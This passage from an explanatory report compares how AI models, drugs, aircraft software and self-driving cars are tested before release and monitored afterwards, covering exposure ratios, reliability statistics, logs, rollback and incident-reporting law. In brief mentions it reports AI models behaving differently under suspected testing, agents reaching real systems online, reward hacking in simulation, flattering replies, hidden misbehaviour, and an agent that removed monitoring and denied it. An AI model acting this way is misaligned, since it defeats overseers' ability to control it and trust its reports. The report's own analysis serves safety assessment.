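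A developer can try to measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without the clues that give the test away. Copying the model makes this kind of paired experiment easy. If the model misbehaves equally often in both versions, and there is good reason to think it was suspicious in only one, suspicion probably matters little. The developer could also alter the model's internal activity to reduce its suspicion, much as Kirk and colleagues made a model more or less friendly, but this might change other behaviour as well.

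Removing the clues that reveal a test is harder for agents than for chatbots. Testers can replay real users' conversations to a chatbot, but an agent's test has to supply believable files, websites and error messages for hours, and a single inconsistency may show the agent that it is being tested. Live internet access would make the test more convincing, but OpenAI and AISI have both restricted that access after their agents used it to reach real systems.

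## Exposure, detection and withdrawal compared

Restricting agents' internet access makes tests safer, but it also leaves more of their behaviour to be discovered after release, when a product's exposure may be thousands of times larger than it was in testing.

| Product and unit | Tested | Later use | Use for each unit tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, infants | 10,054 | 600,000–900,000 | 60–90 |
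| Vioxx, patients | 4,047 | More than 80 million | 20,000 |
| ChatGPT, replies in one day | 1.3 million | 2.5 billion | 1,900 |
| ChatGPT, replies in three months | 1.3 million | 225 billion | 170,000 |
| ChatGPT, people | 981 | 1.2 billion a week | 1.2 million |

The Vioxx row uses VIGOR, the trial that revealed the heart attacks, although its results came a year after approval. For replies, the table uses all the conversations in OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, which were spread over four models, so the ratio for any one model would be higher. The 981 people took part in the OpenAI–MIT trial, which was not a release test either.

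According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company, ChatGPT gained 200 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. OpenAI disclosed the figure of 2.5 billion daily messages before that growth, so the real ratios for replies are probably higher. Even at 2.5 billion a day, ChatGPT would pass Vioxx's ratio in about ten days.

A patient and a message are very different units, though. Someone who takes a painkiller for a year is exposed to its heart attack risk for that whole year, whereas a typical ChatGPT user sends about 15 messages a week, and a bad answer to one of them may do no harm. Messages are a sensible unit when testing for invented facts, which can appear in any reply. Testing for loneliness or psychosis has to be counted in people, and by that measure ChatGPT has had the least testing of anything in the table.

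The choice of unit matters for drugs too. VIGOR's Vioxx group contributed about 3,000 patient-years, while American prescriptions accounted for nearly nine million, about 3,000 times as many. The ratio is 20,000 when counting patients worldwide instead of American patient-years.

### Can testing alone prove that a failure is very rare?

Engineers who build aircraft controls faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is then about 10 billion hours. If several copies run at once, the expected wait for the first failure is

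average time to failure / number of copies

Testing would take 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that more than ten copies would rarely be available because such systems are expensive.

AI models are much easier to copy. A million copies would reduce the wait to about 14 months, but only if each had its own realistic inputs.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the fault for the last repair would take about 340,000 years.

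Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. It must run for a billion hours without a failure to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

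*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support different claims about their death rate. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

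| What the test should show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years |
| A rate 5% below human drivers' | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The third and fourth rows assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More common harms are much easier to assess. Demonstrating a match with the rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months.

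A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But running a fleet that large on public roads is a form of deployment, since it exposes other road users to any fault.

### Replies from prior evidence, acceleration and simulation

These calculations assume that the tester knows nothing about the product except its record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that a company normally has reasons to trust a car before it reaches the road. For example, the car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can check that system far more thoroughly than a neural network.

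Suppose the company is already confident, with probability θ, that the car's death rate is at or below an ambitious goal g. It wants confidence c that the rate is no higher than p. Zhao and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief, which is that a car missing the goal is only just worse than p and therefore as hard as possible to expose. For a test without deaths, their result is approximately

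miles needed = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − g)

Suppose a company wants its self-driving cars to have a hundredth of the human death rate. If it starts out 90% sure of meeting that goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the company starts out 10% sure, it needs 476 million miles.

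The reduction in miles comes almost entirely from the initial belief, because the 69 million miles raise the company's confidence only from 90% to 95%. The reduction also disappears when deaths occur. To show a death rate 20% below human drivers' after 43 deaths, this method requires 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as the classical calculation.

One of the paper's authors, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, accepts that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on confidence held before the test. That confidence is often misplaced. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates are often wrong.

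A 90% starting belief would be hard to justify for a language model, because nobody can yet inspect the model and confirm that it lacks a particular fault. Developers have a better case when the safeguard is separate from the model. If ordinary software prevents an agent from sending money, engineers can examine that software directly, and the agent's behaviour matters less.

Accelerated testing skips the uneventful parts of use. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for self-driving cars, describes simulated traffic trained only on dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. If this made testing 1,000 times faster, 275,000 miles could replace 275 million. As with importance sampling, testers have to correct for how rarely such moments occur in ordinary driving. They also have to know which moments are dangerous, which may become clear only much later with chatbots.

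Butler and Finelli considered a simpler kind of acceleration, in which the tester supplies inputs faster than they arrive in normal use. Suppose one machine tests an input every tenth of a second, and the system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. A system that normally receives ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years of testing. One that receives a single input a day would need 1.3 years, because far fewer inputs could make it fail in those ten hours.

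ChatGPT is a slow system of this kind for one user, who sends about two messages a day, but a very fast one for OpenAI, which receives 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second.

Simulation goes further by replacing the real environment. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo, a self-driving car company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated distance is 36 times the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but simulated miles are equivalent evidence only if the simulated roads produce the same failures as real ones.

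In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the test setup is realistic and the program that judges the results is correct. For example, OpenAI's 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking came mostly from flaws in the simulation.

### Voluntary reports and complete logs

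If testing cannot rule out a rare harm, much depends on how soon someone notices it in use. In the United States, manufacturers must report the adverse events they learn of. Doctors must report certain reactions to vaccines, but reporting a drug reaction is mostly voluntary for them and their patients. Weidinger and colleagues therefore overstate the US duty when they write that health providers, patients and manufacturers must all report adverse events.

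Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Reporting can be much better when an injury is unusual and occurs soon after a dose. With RotaShield, for example, the American reporting system received reports of about 47% of cases. The same system helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Weidinger and colleagues say this finding led to a warning and adjusted dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

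Even complete reports would not show how many people had taken the drug without injury, or how many would have fallen ill anyway. Researchers can get both numbers from medical records. In their British data, Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a clearly raised risk among current Vioxx users only after more than three months of continuous use, a pattern that individual reports could hardly have revealed.

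An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt and reply. When a user complains, its staff can look up the conversation, run the same model on it 1,000 times and measure how often the failure occurs. They can then search the logs for similar cases and count both the failures and the chances to fail.

They can also search the logs for a failure that nobody noticed when it happened. OpenAI discovered the breach of the Australian Medicare service this way, about two months after it occurred. A drug regulator can't go back and examine patients whose doctors recorded nothing. But the delay shows that a complete log is of little use until someone searches it for the right thing.

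### What the logs leave out

Logs record what the model wrote but not what happened to the user afterwards. If a user follows dangerous medical advice and ends up in hospital, the log may end with the user thanking the model. Medical records show the illness but seldom mention the chatbot. Linking logs to medical records would help researchers study harms such as psychosis, but it would combine two of the most private records a person has.

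The developer's logs miss some uses of a model and record others in a form that its staff are not allowed to read. A hospital or bank may run a model on its own servers, or have a contract that stops the developer from keeping its data. These customers may well use the model for work in which mistakes are serious. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can download them and run the model without the developer knowing.

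A failure can also be in the logs without anyone recognising it. There are far too many conversations for people to read, so software has to read most of them. The flattering GPT-4o update left evidence in millions of replies, but OpenAI's release tests had no grader for flattery. Failures are even harder to recognise when a model hides its misbehaviour, because the log may look normal.

Suppose 60% of a model's use is recorded in logs that the developer can read, and the developer's graders recognise half of the failures there. The developer then sees 30% of all failures, at least three times the estimated share for serious drug reactions. But the other 70% may include entire kinds of failure that the developer has never seen.

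### From warning to withdrawal

Comparing only Vioxx with the GPT-4o rollback would exaggerate how much faster AI companies withdraw their products.

| Product | Warning | End of use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Lenz's letter, 16 November 1961 | November 1961 | Under two weeks |
| RotaShield | CDC investigation begins, 27 May 1999 | CDC asks doctors to stop, 16 July 1999 | Seven weeks |
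| Vioxx | FDA receives VIGOR's results, June 2000 | 30 September 2004 | Four years and three months |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery obvious, 27 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 | Two days |

A company can take a drug off the market within days if it accepts that the drug is to blame. A dispute over what the heart attacks meant delayed the withdrawal of Vioxx. The GPT-4o update caused no such dispute because anyone could recognise the flattery. If an update instead raised the rate of psychosis by half, its developer could spend months deciding whether the increase was real, even though it could restore the old model in a day.

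Rolling back an AI model takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Withdrawing a drug can leave patients without a treatment, so regulators want good evidence first. A developer can restore last week's model on a suspicion and bring the new one back if the suspicion proves wrong. The earlier model may also have faults, but the developer at least has a record of how it behaved in use.

### One flaw in every copy

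Every Vioxx tablet contained the same drug, but patients' bodies differed, and their heart attacks were spread over years. Copies of a model can all fail on the same day if they receive the same kind of input. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, an average of one fails per day and the rest keep working. If they instead share a flaw that is triggered on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 fail on that day and none can take over the work.

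This has happened in a telephone network. Littlewood and Strigini noted that American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The switches in AT&T's long-distance network were running the same faulty software, which badly disrupted the network for about nine hours.

Adding a different model as a backup helps less than it would if the two models' misses were independent. If each model misses 1 attack in 100, independence would mean that both miss only 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Two language models trained on much of the same text may well share even more weaknesses.

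A developer cannot roll back a model once its weights are openly released. It can take down the official download and publish a warning, but it cannot delete the copies and altered versions that other people have made. Those files can last indefinitely, unlike leftover pills, which run out or expire. Open release also benefits safety, because outside researchers can keep testing the same model for years, even after its developer has lost interest.

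### Each update needs new evidence

Patients in 2004 took the same Vioxx molecule that Merck had tested in the 1990s, so all the evidence from five years of sales was about one product. Successive ChatGPT models may be only a few months apart, and evidence about the old model applies to the new one only to the extent that they behave alike.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can make software less safe by introducing a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. The only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

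Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence from a car's first version remains useful for the second. Suppose the first version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the company is 99% confident that the second version is at least as safe, that version needs another 19 million miles. If the company is 80% confident, the second version needs 170 million miles, more than the first did. It needs more because the company started out 90% sure that the first version met its ambitious goal, but has only a weaker belief about the second, that it is no worse than the first.

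An AI developer can save some of this effort by running the old and new versions on the same prompts. The more alike they behave, the more of the old evidence still applies, but that evidence doesn't cover abilities that only the new version has.

### What companies must report

European and Californian law now require some AI companies to report incidents, though the duties are narrower than those for drugs.

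| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for drugs on sale | Manufacturers | Serious adverse events not described on the label | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | 15 days, or less for deaths and major disruption |
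| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission fine these developers from August 2026. Article 73 depends on the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those rules for many products until as late as December 2027. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

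A drug company must report a serious, unexpected event whether or not it believes the drug was responsible. The EU's AI rules cover incidents that the AI led to, directly or indirectly, so someone must first suspect a connection. SB 53 is narrower still. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. It also covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of its weights.

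SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agent that removed monitoring and then denied it might qualify, depending on how one judges the risk. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users almost certainly would not have qualified.

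These deadlines would have done little about Vioxx, because its harm was visible only in aggregate data. The FDA also requires regular safety summaries, every three months for a drug's first three years on sale and yearly after that. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act specifically requires chatbot companies to report how often users of each model show signs of a mental-health crisis. Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services.
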